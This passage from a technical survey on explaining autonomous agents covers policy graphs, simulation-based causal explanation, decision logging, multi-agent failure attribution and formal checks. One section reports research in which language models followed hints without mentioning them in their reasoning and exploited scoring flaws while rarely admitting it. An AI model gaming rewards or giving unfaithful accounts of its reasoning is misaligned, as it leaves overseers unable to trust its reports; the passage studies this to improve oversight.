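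They start with a discretiser, which converts each raw state of the world into a short list of statements such as "the agent is in the kitchen" and "Ann is out". States with the same list count as one situation. A program then goes through recordings of the agent and estimates three probabilities by counting:

```
P(s)            how often the agent is in situation s
P(a | s)        how often it takes action a in situation s
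P(s' | a, s)    how often action a in situation s leads to s'
```

In the graph, the agent's next step depends only on the current situation. If the coffee agent avoids the kitchen for an hour after a complaint, the discretiser has to include "recent complaint" in its description of the situation. Otherwise the graph will average the agent's behaviour after a complaint with its usual behaviour.

Earlier policy graphs explained an action by the conditions in which it occurs. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), a longer preprint by the same researchers, gives the example of a robot that could report that it moves north when it is south of the delivery area and has the part. A listener would learn when the robot moves north, but not what it is trying to do.

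To infer an agent's purposes, a person proposes a "desire", written ⟨*S_d*, *a_d*⟩, where *S_d* is a set of situations and *a_d* is the action that would fulfil the desire in them. For a cleaning robot, the desire to recharge could combine "the battery is low and the charger is near" with the action of docking. The desire is only a hypothesis that the graph can support or undermine.

The agent's intention in situation *s* is then the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire:

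```
I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(a_d | last situation on the path)
```

The sum covers every path that leads from *s* to a situation in *S_d* without fulfilling the desire on the way. Loops can make the number of paths infinite, so the program works backwards from *S_d* and ignores contributions below a small cut-off, usually 0.0001. An intention in this sense is a prediction about behaviour, unlike a BDI agent's intention, which is an inspectable data structure.

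### An example with 100 coffee runs

Suppose an engineer watches the opaque coffee agent for 100 runs. It always passes through the corridor, then goes to the kitchen 60 times and to Ann's office 40 times. In the kitchen it gets coffee 54 times out of 60, and in the office 30 times out of 40. Otherwise it leaves without any. The engineer proposes two desires, kitchen coffee and office coffee:

| Situation | Share of observations | Intention: kitchen coffee | Intention: office coffee |
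|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 50% | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 |
| Kitchen | 30% | 54/60 = 0.90 | 0 |
| Office | 20% | 0 | 30/40 = 0.75 |

The person who wants the explanation sets a commitment threshold *C*, and the method ignores any intention below it. When the agent is in the corridor and *C* = 0.5, the answer to "what do you intend to do?" is to get kitchen coffee. The answer to "why are you going to the kitchen?" is that going there raises the probability of getting kitchen coffee from 0.54 to 0.90. To answer "how?", the method follows the most promising path through the graph and lists the actions along it.

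Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure interpretability by how often the agent has an intention above the threshold, and reliability by how likely it is to fulfil that intention. If the engineer counts the strongest intention in each situation, the example gives these results:

| Threshold *C* | Observations with an intention | Average chance of fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 84% |
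| 0.8 | 30% | 90% |

A sceptical user can choose a high threshold and get fewer but safer explanations. Better descriptions of the agent's situation can ease this trade-off. Suppose the agent goes to the office whenever Ann is in and to the kitchen whenever she is out. If the engineer splits the situation "corridor" in two, according to whether Ann is in, the agent has an intention of at least 0.75 in every situation, and the average chance of fulfilment at *C* = 0.5 rises from 69% to 84%.

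However, each extra yes-or-no statement can double the number of situations, which leaves fewer observations of each. According to the preprint, the situations that most need explaining are often rare. In its example, an agent should move up only at a green light, which seldom appears. One discretiser separates green from the other colours, while another separates red and groups green with yellow. The usual measure of uncertainty about the agent's next action ranks the second higher, even though that discretiser does not distinguish the only light that earns a reward.

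### Two agents making soup

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked-AI, a simple video game in which two agents put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, scoop it into a dish and deliver it. Most of the agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score, and only deliveries earned points. The researchers stopped training early, so the agents still behaved erratically at times. They built each policy graph from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. The proposed desires were to put an onion in an empty pot, to add one to a partly filled pot and to deliver soup.

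The preprint gives figures for a threshold of 0.5. In a layout where each agent could reach only part of the kitchen, one agent had an attributed intention 77% of the time (interpretability), and the expected chance of fulfilment was 91% (reliability). In a more cramped layout, the agents that specialised in delivery had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time, since they spent much of the game apparently idle. An agent that moved at random also had high reliability, but it had an attributed intention less than 0.1% of the time. The reliability figure therefore means little without the interpretability figure.

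Two agents had no intentions in the divided layout. They couldn't reach the pots or the serving area, so none of the proposed desires fitted them. Their partners still depended on the items these agents passed over the counter, so a missing intention may only mean that nobody has proposed the right desire.

For example, in the cramped layout, an agent holding a dish stands in front of a pot of finished soup, with its partner to the southwest. The agent's intention to deliver soup is 0.505, just above the threshold. The program explains that the agent would interact with the pot because this furthers delivery, raising the intention by 0.08. Its explanation of how the agent would deliver the soup has four steps: interact with the pot, go right, go down and interact with the serving area.

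The intention is so low because the agent often leaves the soup for its partner. A closer look at the graph shows that the partner might be about to pick up a dish, and if it has a dish but no soup to put in it, it gets stuck and stops cooking. The three standard answers contain none of this. They also can't show why the agent left the soup on a particular occasion, because the graph records what usually happens. The preprint reports an intention of 0.82 for what appears to be the same situation, described without the partner's position. A user who saw only that number would greatly overestimate how committed the agent is when the partner stands to the southwest.

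Plotting the intentions over time can help a developer find faults. In one run in the divided layout, an agent had no intention for about 80 steps. Both pots held soup, but its partner kept passing it onions instead of the dish it needed. Later, the agent stood next to the serving area holding soup but didn't deliver it. Instead, it kept turning and trying to pick up an onion from the counter. This situation had never occurred in the recordings. The researchers suspect that the agent had learned to keep the counter clear, which is a specific hypothesis the developer can test.

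### When the graph is wrong

The program calculates the reliability figure from the graph's own probabilities, so the figure can be high but wrong if the graph omits something that affects the agent's behaviour.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also tried a more independent check in the preprint. For each graph, they built a copy of the agent that picks actions with the frequencies in the graph, then compared its score with the original's. In the divided layout, one pair of agents normally scored about 108 points. The copy did about as well when the description included the partner's location, but scored zero when it was left out. Yet the preprint reports little difference between the intention metrics for these descriptions.

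An engineer should therefore check both measures and count how often the agent fulfils the intentions attributed to it in new recordings. A matching score isn't proof either, because a copy could get the same score in a different way.

### Separating choice from luck

An intention of 0.54 could mean that the coffee agent goes to the kitchen only some of the time, or that it always goes and finds the machine broken on almost half its visits. Montese (2026) points out in *Explaining Agent Intentions* that the standard definition of intention mixes what the agent chooses with what the environment allows.

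Her remedy is a "potential intention", the highest value the intention could reach if the agent chose every action to fulfil the desire. If the kitchen machine always works, the potential intention in the corridor is 1, and the gap between 0.54 and 1 comes from the agent's choices. If the machine works only 54% of the time and the agent always tries it, both values are 0.54.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses a stricter test. An agent intends to reach a set of states only if, from every starting state, it has the highest achievable probability of getting there:

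```
P_agent(reach the set from s) = P_max(reach the set from s),  for every s
```

By this test, the agent with the broken machine intends to get kitchen coffee and the other one doesn't. The definition assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly and acts optimally. A learned agent that still occasionally makes a random move could fail the test for nearly every goal, so the size of the gap is probably more useful in practice.

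Montese's main example is an autonomous car about to change lanes when another vehicle cuts in. The car brakes hard and stops. It could also have slowed gently, or kept its speed and expected the other driver to yield. To explain the stop, the method retrieves the intentions attributed to the car at that moment and checks which of them the stop furthered. The explanation might be that the car had a high intention to avoid collisions and that stopping helped it do so.

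This doesn't yet explain why the car gave up the lane change. Montese wants the car to be able to answer that it meant both to change lanes and to stay safe, and that it put safety first when the other vehicle appeared. Potential intentions should help identify which goals the car is actively pursuing at each moment, and its choices between them would then show its priorities. She also plans to map which goals conflict, support each other or have no effect on each other. Her paper briefly describes doctoral research in progress and reports no evaluation, so the car's answer illustrates the aim, not a result.

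The earlier work on real driving data shows how much the method depends on what the recordings contain. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) applied it to nuScenes, a set of short recorded driving scenes. The proposed desires included unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign or driving at speed towards pedestrians, so that the graph could also reveal bad driving. But nuScenes doesn't include the colour of traffic lights, so the researchers had to assume the light was red. A car that drove through a green light would look the same in the graph as one that ran a red light.

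### Rerunning the scene

A policy graph contains no information about actions that the agent never took in the recorded situations. If the car never braked gently when another vehicle cut in, the graph can't show what would have happened if it had. A simulator can, if it models the situation well enough.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a method that uses simulation in this way. It builds on a psychological theory that people identify causes by imagining variations on what happened and noticing which features accompany the outcome. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems via Conversations and Explanations* (Gyevnar, 2024) reports that an earlier attempt, which mapped a car's decisions to a fixed network of probabilities, produced explanations that were too general.

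In the paper's main example, another vehicle cuts in front of an autonomous car and slows down to turn right, and the car changes lanes. A passenger asks why. CEMA then takes these steps:

1. It goes back to a point before the lane change.
2. It simulates the scene from there many times. Other vehicles may have different destinations or take different routes in each simulation, and the car responds to them.
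3. It notes whether the car changed lanes in each simulation, and how well the car did on measures such as journey time, comfort and collisions.
4. It compares the simulations with and without the lane change to find reasons.

In its last step, CEMA produces two kinds of reasons. To find reasons about the car's own aims, it subtracts the average results of the simulations without the lane change from those of the simulations with it. Suppose the car changed lanes in 60 of 100 simulations and took 20 seconds on average to reach its goal, compared with 28 seconds in the other 40. If the other measures barely differ, CEMA will answer that changing lanes decreases the time to the goal.

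To find reasons that involve other vehicles, CEMA describes each simulation by yes-or-no features, such as "vehicle 1 slows down" or "vehicle 1 stops". It then fits a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts from these features whether the car changes lanes. If vehicle 1 slowed down in 54 of the 60 simulations with a lane change but in 6 of the other 40, slowing down will get a large weight. CEMA analyses the time before the lane change separately from the time during and after it, because a feature could encourage the lane change at one moment and discourage it at another, and the two effects would cancel out in a single analysis.

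A passenger can ask CEMA follow-up questions. In the published conversation, CEMA explains that the lane change saves time because vehicle 1 will be slower, and that it will be slower because it will decelerate and turn right. CEMA also answers contrastive questions such as "why aren't you going straight?" by comparing simulations that contain the foil (here, going straight) with simulations that contain what the car did. The researchers translated each question into a formal query by hand, and a program with fixed grammar rules wrote the sentences.

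### How well CEMA finds causes

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four driving scenarios with 100 simulations per question. Its answers agreed with explanations that experts had written for the same scenarios. The researchers then added lanes to the first scenario and raised the number of vehicles to 20, which produced 180 features, most of them irrelevant. CEMA still ranked the original causes highest. It also found the right causes with far fewer simulations, although more simulations made the weights clearer.

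In another test, they made the predictions about other drivers less and less accurate, until every behaviour was about equally likely. The ranking hardly changed. This is reassuring, but the test covers only errors in those predictions. A simulator with no pedestrians will never return a pedestrian as the cause, however many times it runs.

These results are limited evidence about opaque agents, because the car used IGP2, a planner designed to be interpretable, and CEMA had access to the quantities that IGP2 optimises. The expert explanations came from the paper that introduced IGP2, and that paper shares an author with the CEMA paper. Gyevnar and colleagues argue that CEMA needs only a model that can simulate the system, and such a model could include a trained neural network. The reasons about other vehicles would probably carry over to such a network, since an engineer can run it in the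 simulator and see when it changes lanes. The reasons about aims are more doubtful. The lane change shortens the journey, but the network may simply have learned to change lanes whenever brake lights come on ahead.

An effect of the decision can also appear in the statistics as a cause. One of CEMA's features is whether another vehicle is slower than the car, and CEMA measures it partly after the lane change has begun. A car that moves into an empty lane can speed up, so the vehicle it left behind may be slower only because of the lane change. Measuring features before the decision is therefore safer, but it may miss some causes, because the car also acts on what it expects others to do.

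*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* instead uses a structural causal model, which makes the direction of each influence explicit by specifying in advance which variables can affect which others. Gyevnar and colleagues avoided such models because they can become unmanageably large in traffic and may need frequent rebuilding as the scene changes.

### The agent's own account

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the coffee agent uses such a model to choose, it could store that text as a possible explanation of its choice. The text is already in English, is about the particular run, and often includes alternatives that the model rejected.

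The text is also model output, and it can omit what decided the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

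In another experiment, models were trained in six settings where a flaw in the scoring let a wrong answer earn full marks. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Someone who read only the reasoning would usually have missed the exploit.

The models in that study are now old, and the percentages don't apply to every task. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, so it has little need to write about the hint. When a task takes many steps, the model may need to write them out to reach the answer, and the text is likely to reveal more. Rates also differ between models, as they did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, so engineers need to repeat the check when they replace the model.

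Language models are no more reliable when they explain another agent's decisions. Gyevnar and colleagues considered using ChatGPT as a baseline for CEMA but found its explanations very inconsistent and only sometimes correct. Montese asks whether reliable explanations are always possible for agents that contain language models, but leaves the question open.

### What to log instead

An engineer should store the model's written reasoning but must not record it in the decision log as the criterion for the choice. The written reasoning, like the hand-typed criteria in TriQPAN, may not match what made the decision. A developer can fix such a mismatch in TriQPAN's code, but nobody can do this for a language model's reasoning.

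A log for the language-model version of the coffee agent could separate what is known from what the model claims:

| Entry | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and complete input | What information the model had |
| List of plans offered to the model | Which alternatives it could choose |
| The model's output and the agent's actions | What it chose and what the agent did |
| Rules applied by the surrounding program | Actual criteria, such as a ban on spending money |
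| The model's written reasoning | What the model gave as its reason |

The complete input matters most when somebody doubts the stated reason. Suppose the model writes that it chose the kitchen because the kitchen was closest, but its input also included a note from a manager who dislikes the shop. An engineer can remove the note, run the same model several times and see whether it now chooses the shop. Without the stored input, the engineer could not find out that the note existed.

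Engineers can also reduce how much the model decides. The model could estimate the quality and cost of each coffee, and an ordinary program could apply a rating formula and choose the option with the highest rating. The agent could then correctly explain that it chose the kitchen because the kitchen had the highest rating. Engineers still couldn't see how the model made its estimates, but they could find the values in the log and compare them with real prices and staff complaints.

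If the model makes the whole choice, the coffee agent can't reliably identify which preference led it to reject an available plan, so its contract requires it to say so. When asked why it didn't go to the shop, it could answer, "I had enough money for the shop. The reason I wrote down was that the kitchen was closer, but nobody has checked whether that was why I chose it."

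## Explaining systems of many components and many agents

Most autonomous systems contain several components that work in different ways, and the reason for an action can involve all of them. An engineer may be able to explain each component but not the system as a whole.

*From Explanation Correctness to Explanation Goodness* (Schwammberger, 2024) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner wants to know why it didn't clean a certain room. A defective sensor may have stopped the robot from learning its map properly, or the robot may have been unable to get over a cable in the doorway. The owner doesn't know which component to ask about, and shouldn't need to.

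### A collision that no single component explains

In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* (2024), Winikoff describes an imaginary accident in which a self-driving car hits a pedestrian who is partly hidden behind the packages they are carrying. An investigator asks the car why it didn't stop. It answers that another car was close behind and that it couldn't perform an alternative manoeuvre. The investigator follows up on the second reason and eventually finds that the car had given priority to avoiding the vehicles behind and beside it because its image-processing software had not recognised the pedestrian as human.

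The car has three components:

- Sensing and control recognises obstacles, follows the road and manages speed.
- A set of rules covers common situations, such as changing lanes or making way for an ambulance.
- A planner takes over in unusual situations. Its top priority is to avoid harming pedestrians, followed by avoiding damage to vehicles with people in them, and then to empty vehicles and property.

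Before the collision, the sensing and control component detects an obstacle but rejects stopping because of the car behind. It calls the rules component, which rejects a lane change. The planner then rates slowing down and hitting the obstacle as the least bad option.

If only the planner were explained, it would appear to have worked correctly, since it chose hitting an object over hitting an occupied vehicle. An explanation of the image classifier alone could show why it mistook the pedestrian for a heap of packages, but not why the car failed to stop for an obstacle it had detected. On an empty road, the car could probably have braked for packages too. The classifier's mistake led to a collision only in combination with the traffic and the planner's priorities.

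### One interface and several explainers

In Winikoff's architecture, each component has its own decision log and its own explainer agent, which uses whatever technique suits that component. A component with BDI plans could use the goal-plan methods, while an image classifier might need a technique that highlights the influential parts of a picture. The user talks only to an interface agent, which passes questions to the explainers and filters their answers using a model of what the user already knows. If engineers add a component to the car, they add a log and an explainer for it without changing the rest of the architecture.

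The investigator's questions could pass through the architecture as follows. The first answer and the final finding come from Winikoff, and the steps in between are a reconstruction.

| Question | Explainer that answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why didn't you stop? | Sensing and control | A car was close behind, and no alternative manoeuvre was possible (see rules and planner) |
| Why was no alternative possible? | Rules and planner | A lane change would have hit the car alongside, and hitting an occupied vehicle was worse than hitting the obstacle |
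| Why was that worse? | Planner | The obstacle was not a person (see sensing and control) |
| Why did you believe that? | Sensing and control | Packages hid much of the pedestrian from the camera |

This works only if the investigator can select one part of an answer and ask about it, so Winikoff proposes standard ways of joining the parts, such as "and" and "but". Answers also need references to other components, such as those in brackets in the table, because the interface agent uses them to direct the next question.

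A component has to store these references while it runs. Engineers could give every message between components an ID number and have the receiving component log that number beside the belief it formed. Without this link, the investigator would learn that the planner believed the obstacle wasn't human, but couldn't trace that belief to the classifier.

Answers can also include a level of confidence. Suppose the classifier reported only 75% confidence that the obstacle wasn't a person, but passed the planner just the label "not a person". Both explainers could answer accurately, and the investigator might still miss that the planner hadn't accounted for a one-in-four chance that the obstacle was a person. The link between the logs should therefore preserve both the classifier's reported confidence and what the planner received.

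The user model helps a passenger who wants a short answer. It is riskier for an investigator, because a wrong guess about what they already know could remove a crucial detail from the explanation. Letting investigators switch off this filtering would be sensible.

### Finding the right explainer

The simplest way to route a question is to send it to every explainer and let the ones that can't help reply "don't ask me". This is easy to build if each explainer can tell whether a question concerns its component. However, the interface agent may receive several answers that don't fit together, or none at all, and Winikoff leaves open what it should do then.

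Alternatively, the interface agent can choose the explainer itself. If only the rules can order a lane change, a fixed index of actions is enough. If several components can order the same action, each can tag the actions it orders. When somebody asks "why did you change lanes?", the interface agent looks up the tag and sends the question to the right explainer.

"Why didn't you stop?" is harder to answer because there is no action to tag. The interface agent has to work out how the car could have stopped and which components prevented it. In the collision, all three contributed. Every component could log the alternatives it rejected, as in TriQPAN events, or the explainers could explore with their components what might have happened.

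Neither solution fully covers an action that no component considered. Suppose the investigator asks why the car didn't sound its horn, and all three explainers reply "don't ask me". The car may never have considered the horn, which would be an important finding about its design. The explainers therefore need a separate reply for "my component could have done this but didn't consider it". They can give that reply only if the logs include every option the component considered.

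### Using the log or asking the component

An explainer can use only the log, or it can also query the component. Using only the log keeps the explanation software separate from the driving software, and still works if the accident has destroyed the car's computer. But the log may need to hold a lot of data.

Querying the component can reduce this. To find out why the classifier missed the pedestrian, the explainer could rerun it on the same image, then on versions with some of the packages removed. The component can also generate plausible alternatives when the user hasn't stated a foil. But the explainer must query the software version the car was running at the time, and it should use a copy so that it doesn't slow down a car that is still driving. The explainer can reasonably use the log to establish what happened and query the component about alternatives.

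Winikoff prefers separate logs because the components have different needs, but an investigator then has to put the logs' entries in order. If two components' clocks differ by 0.2 seconds, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 3 metres, it can look as if the planner acted before the sensors detected anything. Message IDs also help with ordering, because a component can't receive a message before another has sent it.

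Winikoff offers this as a proposal with a list of open research questions and reports no implementation. Engineers can see from the architecture what they would have to build, but not yet how well an interface agent would handle a real investigation.

### Deciding when to explain

The car in Winikoff's scenario waits for a question. Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*, proposed a loop in which a system also decides for itself when somebody needs an explanation. They adapted it from IBM's MAPE loop (monitor, analyse, plan, execute), which engineers use for software that adjusts its own behaviour. Their version is called MAB-EX:

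1. Monitor: the system collects sensor data and commands, and possibly its interactions with the user and its earlier explanations.
2. Analyse: it checks whether somebody needs an explanation. The user may have asked for one, or the system may have detected something unusual, such as irregular sensor data, a sudden change in how the user interacts with it or a series of contradictory commands.
3. Build: it uses an explanation model, which links events to the system's reactions, to find the likely causes. The result is in an internal format.
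4. Explain: it turns the result into something the recipient can understand, using a model of that recipient's preferences. The recipient can be another machine.

Schwammberger and Klös's *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) explains that the last two steps are separate so that the system can present the same causes differently to different people. If the system does something that its explanation model doesn't cover, experts or a learning program can update the model so that the system can explain the behaviour next time.

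Blumreiter and colleagues illustrate the loop with roadworks on a narrow street. Approaching cars register with a controller, which tells them to pass or stop. One driver has to stop even though the roadworks are on the opposite side and the road ahead looks clear. The system explains that cars are coming through from the other end and that a priority vehicle has registered. The driver may not be able to see either of these things.

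They sketch two ways to build this explanation. In one, an engineer writes a tree with "vehicle stops" at the top and possible reasons below it, each with a condition the system can check. This is easy to add to an existing system, but it covers only reasons the engineer anticipated. In the other, the system uses executable rules with an explanation attached to each. If the driver asks why a priority vehicle is registered, the system searches back for the event that made this true and finds that an emergency vehicle approached. It could also run the rules forward to answer "when will I be allowed to pass?"

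*From Specification Models to Explanation Models* points out that building explanations at run time makes most sense for complex systems whose designers can't predict every situation that will need explaining. The coffee agent doesn't need this, because its 46 questions can all be prepared in advance. For systems that do, *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) describes an extension of MAB-EX that uses a digital twin, a software model of the physical system, as the explaining module.

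The analysis step is easy in the roadworks example, because the system explains itself whenever the controller refuses a car in that lane. On an ordinary journey, the system would have to distinguish behaviour that puzzles the passenger from behaviour that is just unusual. If a car makes 300 decisions on a trip and wrongly flags 3% of them, its passenger gets nine unwanted explanations.

The best time to explain also depends on the situation. A warning that the car will slow down for a damaged road is most useful beforehand, but an explanation of an emergency stop can usually wait until the danger has passed. Schwammberger treats when to explain as a separate question from where and what to explain, and cites work by Bairy and colleagues that starts to define timing formally. At the 2024 IEEE/ACM workshop on explainability engineering, Bairy and Fränzle proposed using a supervisory control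 system to target explanations. Blumreiter and colleagues only sketched their roadworks example, and did not test with drivers whether the explanation came at a useful moment.

### When no agent chose the outcome

At the roadworks, a single controller decides who passes, so its rules contain most of the explanation. But groups of agents can produce results that none of them chose.

Suppose three coffee agents in the same office each receive an order at 9:50 for coffee before a 10:00 meeting. All three have staff cards and prefer free coffee, so they go to the kitchen, where the machine takes four minutes per cup. The third cup is ready at 10:02. Each agent can truthfully say that it chose the kitchen because the coffee there is free. But the third cup is late because all three chose the kitchen, and none of their logs contains a decision to form a queue.

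Winikoff raises this problem when he asks what should happen if there isn't a single responsible component, for example when several agents interact under a protocol. The multi-level framework from Yan and colleagues explains only individual agents so far. They name three further dimensions that explanations could cover, and these make a useful checklist for the queue:

- interaction, since the agents didn't tell each other where they were going
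- environment, since there was only one machine
- organisation, since no rule decided who should use it first

A staff member might need to know only that three agents were using one machine, while a developer would want to know that the agents never exchanged their plans, because that needs fixing.

Each agent's contribution is also difficult to measure. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method called C3, which keeps everything before a decision fixed, varies one agent's message or action and measures the effect on the team's result. Suppose the shop is close enough for any of the three agents to get back by 10:00, so that sending any one of them would prevent the delay. If an engineer tests them one at a time, each appears fully responsible, and their shares add up to 300%.

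*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among steps that interact. It averages what each change adds over every order in which the changes could be made. In the coffee example, sending the first agent to the shop prevents the delay, and sending the others adds nothing. Each agent comes first in a third of the orders, so each has a share of 1/3. The totals are sensible, but someone still has to find out that the queue formed because the agents lacked information about each other.

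### Agents that supply missing information

Sometimes an agent needs information from another agent to explain its own behaviour. The car at the roadworks can report that it was ordered to stop, but it needs the controller to supply the reason, which is the emergency vehicle. Schwammberger describes a refinement of MAB-EX in which several systems can contribute to an explanation, so one can fill the gap when another's explanation model is incomplete.

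Blumreiter and colleagues list such cooperative explanations among the open challenges. The systems need a shared vocabulary, so that "priority vehicle" means the same thing to the car and the controller. They may also have to infer reasons from each other's behaviour. Some older machines can't explain themselves and would need a separate explainer that relies on observation. BDI agents could use the AskWhy and TellWhy messages from AgentSpeaX, but those define only how to request and send reasons.

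When a system gives a reason that it got from another system, it should also name the source. If the controller is wrong about the emergency vehicle, a car that repeats the controller's reason as fact will mislead the driver. The car can avoid this by answering "the controller reported an emergency vehicle", just as the coffee agent should answer "I believed Ann was out". An investigator then knows to question the controller next.

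### Which agent caused the failure, and when

Much of the recent experimental work concerns teams of language-model agents. One agent might search the web, another might read files, and a third might coordinate the other two. When the team gets a task wrong, its developer wants to know which agent made the mistake that caused the failure, and at which step. Researchers call this problem failure attribution.

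Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, made the problem precise. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent *i* at step *t* is decisive if correcting it would have rescued the run:

```
Z(original run) = 1   and   Z(run with step t corrected) = 0
```

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest counts as the cause. Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems into a benchmark called Who&When. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before the three discussed them.

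The researchers then tested three ways of using GPT-4o, a language model, to find the decisive mistakes. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half contained the mistake. The table gives averages over hand-built and automatically generated teams, with and without access to the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
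|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The headline results of 53.5% and 14.2% come from different methods, and the method that was best at finding the agent was worse than chance at finding the step. On the longest logs (93 to 130 steps), all three methods almost never found the correct step.

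They were more useful for spotting patterns. In the hand-built team, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall. That may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve first, but it doesn't help someone investigating a particular failure.

Later methods do better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that first maps which steps used information from earlier ones. It then traces the final error back along these links and looks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. Using GPT-4o and without the correct answer to the task, EMFA found the right step in 32.8% of the hand-built team's failures and 50% of the others. The best results from Zhang and colleagues under the same conditions were 8.8%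 and 16.6%.

Most of that gain came before EMFA. GraphTracer, a 2025 method that uses a specially trained model, had already reached about 28% and 44%. EMFA is still wrong about the step at least half the time, and its lead over the previous best method, CHIEF, is 2 runs out of 58 for the hand-built team. EMFA also did worse with the three other language models Liao and colleagues tried, so developers shouldn't expect the same accuracy from every model.

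### What the logs leave out

Some of the difficulty comes from incomplete logs. Who&When contains what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. An agent that searched for the wrong person, for example, may have followed a faulty instruction from the coordinator. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) estimates that the missing inputs make reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of Who&When cases.

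The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failures with full inputs, outputs, tool records and system settings. An attribution program that could search all of these records and had the correct answer to the task found the agent responsible 65.9% of the time and the step responsible 30.3% of the time. Without the inputs and settings, these figures fell to about 54% and 17%. Removing this information nearly halved the accuracy for steps, which is good evidence for storing each model's complete input in the decision log.

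### Whether there is one culprit

Chen and colleagues also define the decisive step differently. Suppose a research agent invents a fact and a checking agent fails to catch it. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. Zhang and colleagues blame the research agent if correcting the invented fact would have rescued the run. The two benchmarks could therefore list different agents as responsible for the same failure.

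Experts don't agree on which steps cause a failure either. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three specialists independently marked every step they thought had led to failure in 289 runs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by just one of them. In one example, the experts disagreed because one expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it was acceptable to start by writing code.

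The researchers conclude that the low scores on earlier benchmarks come mainly from assuming a single cause. They had language models rank the suspect steps, then compared the results with a ranking based on how many experts had marked each step. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 for the hand-built team and 0.79 for the generated ones. Random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31, respectively.

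These results make a ranked list look more useful than a single verdict. They don't show how much the single-cause assumption lowered the earlier scores, because the new study also used different models, labels and scoring. Some of the disagreement may reflect how strict each expert was, since experts could mark as many steps as they liked.

### Rerunning the failure

A mistake is decisive if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted differently, but many methods never test this. The method in *Who Broke the System?* (2026) has a language model read the log and judge which correction would have rescued the run. EMFA's final check is also a model's judgement.

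In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished log. They cite an earlier study in which failures to verify results were also common in successful runs. A reader who finds such a lapse in a failed run may therefore blame it for a failure that would have happened anyway.

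Their remedy is to restore a saved state from the middle of the run, change only the suspected cause in the history that the agent sees, and let the agent continue. A language model's output varies between attempts, so an engineer normally has to repeat this many times, with and without the change. *Causal Agent Replay* reruns a single step in this way and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, but it has been validated only on artificial examples with known causes. In Chen and colleagues' tests, rerunning raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a modest gain for the extra computing.

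A restored state can also differ from the original without anybody noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random, then compared restored runs with the original ones. At a failure rate of 5%, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original, and at 20%, 20 did. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

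The saved states lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored it, all 24 runs matched. The final score was the same in every case, so checking outcomes alone would have missed the differences. The experiment used no language model, and it isn't known how much such errors affect real teams. Still, engineers can check for them with little effort by comparing an unchanged rerun with the original before they trust a changed one.

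To measure the full effect of a mistake, the engineer must also restart from a point before it happened. If an agent wrongly deleted a file, for example, giving the later agents a corrected history while the file is still missing would create a situation that could never have occurred.

Even a successful rerun may identify a fix instead of the original cause. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by whether its proposed fix works when replayed, and notes that an effective fix need not be at the earliest cause. Sending the third coffee agent to the shop would prevent the late cup, even though the underlying problem is that the agents don't share their plans. A developer may be satisfied with any fix that works, but an investigator assigning blame for a collision also needs to know what each component was supposed to do, which reruns can't establish.

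## Proving that explanations are correct and that a system is explainable

Engineers often describe the intended behaviour of safety-critical components with a formal model, which defines mathematically what states a component can be in and how it can move between them. A program called a model checker can then examine every behaviour the model allows, which repeated runs of the system cannot do. Engineers use such models to prove, for example, that two self-driving cars will never collide at a crossing. Some researchers now also use them to prove properties of explanations.

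A proof can show that a particular explanation is correct, or that a system always gives somebody enough information to know why something happened. Neither property guarantees the other. A robot might compute a correct explanation and never show it to anyone. An auction house that published every bid would let losing bidders find out why they lost, even if it never explained anything.

### Explanations that follow from a model

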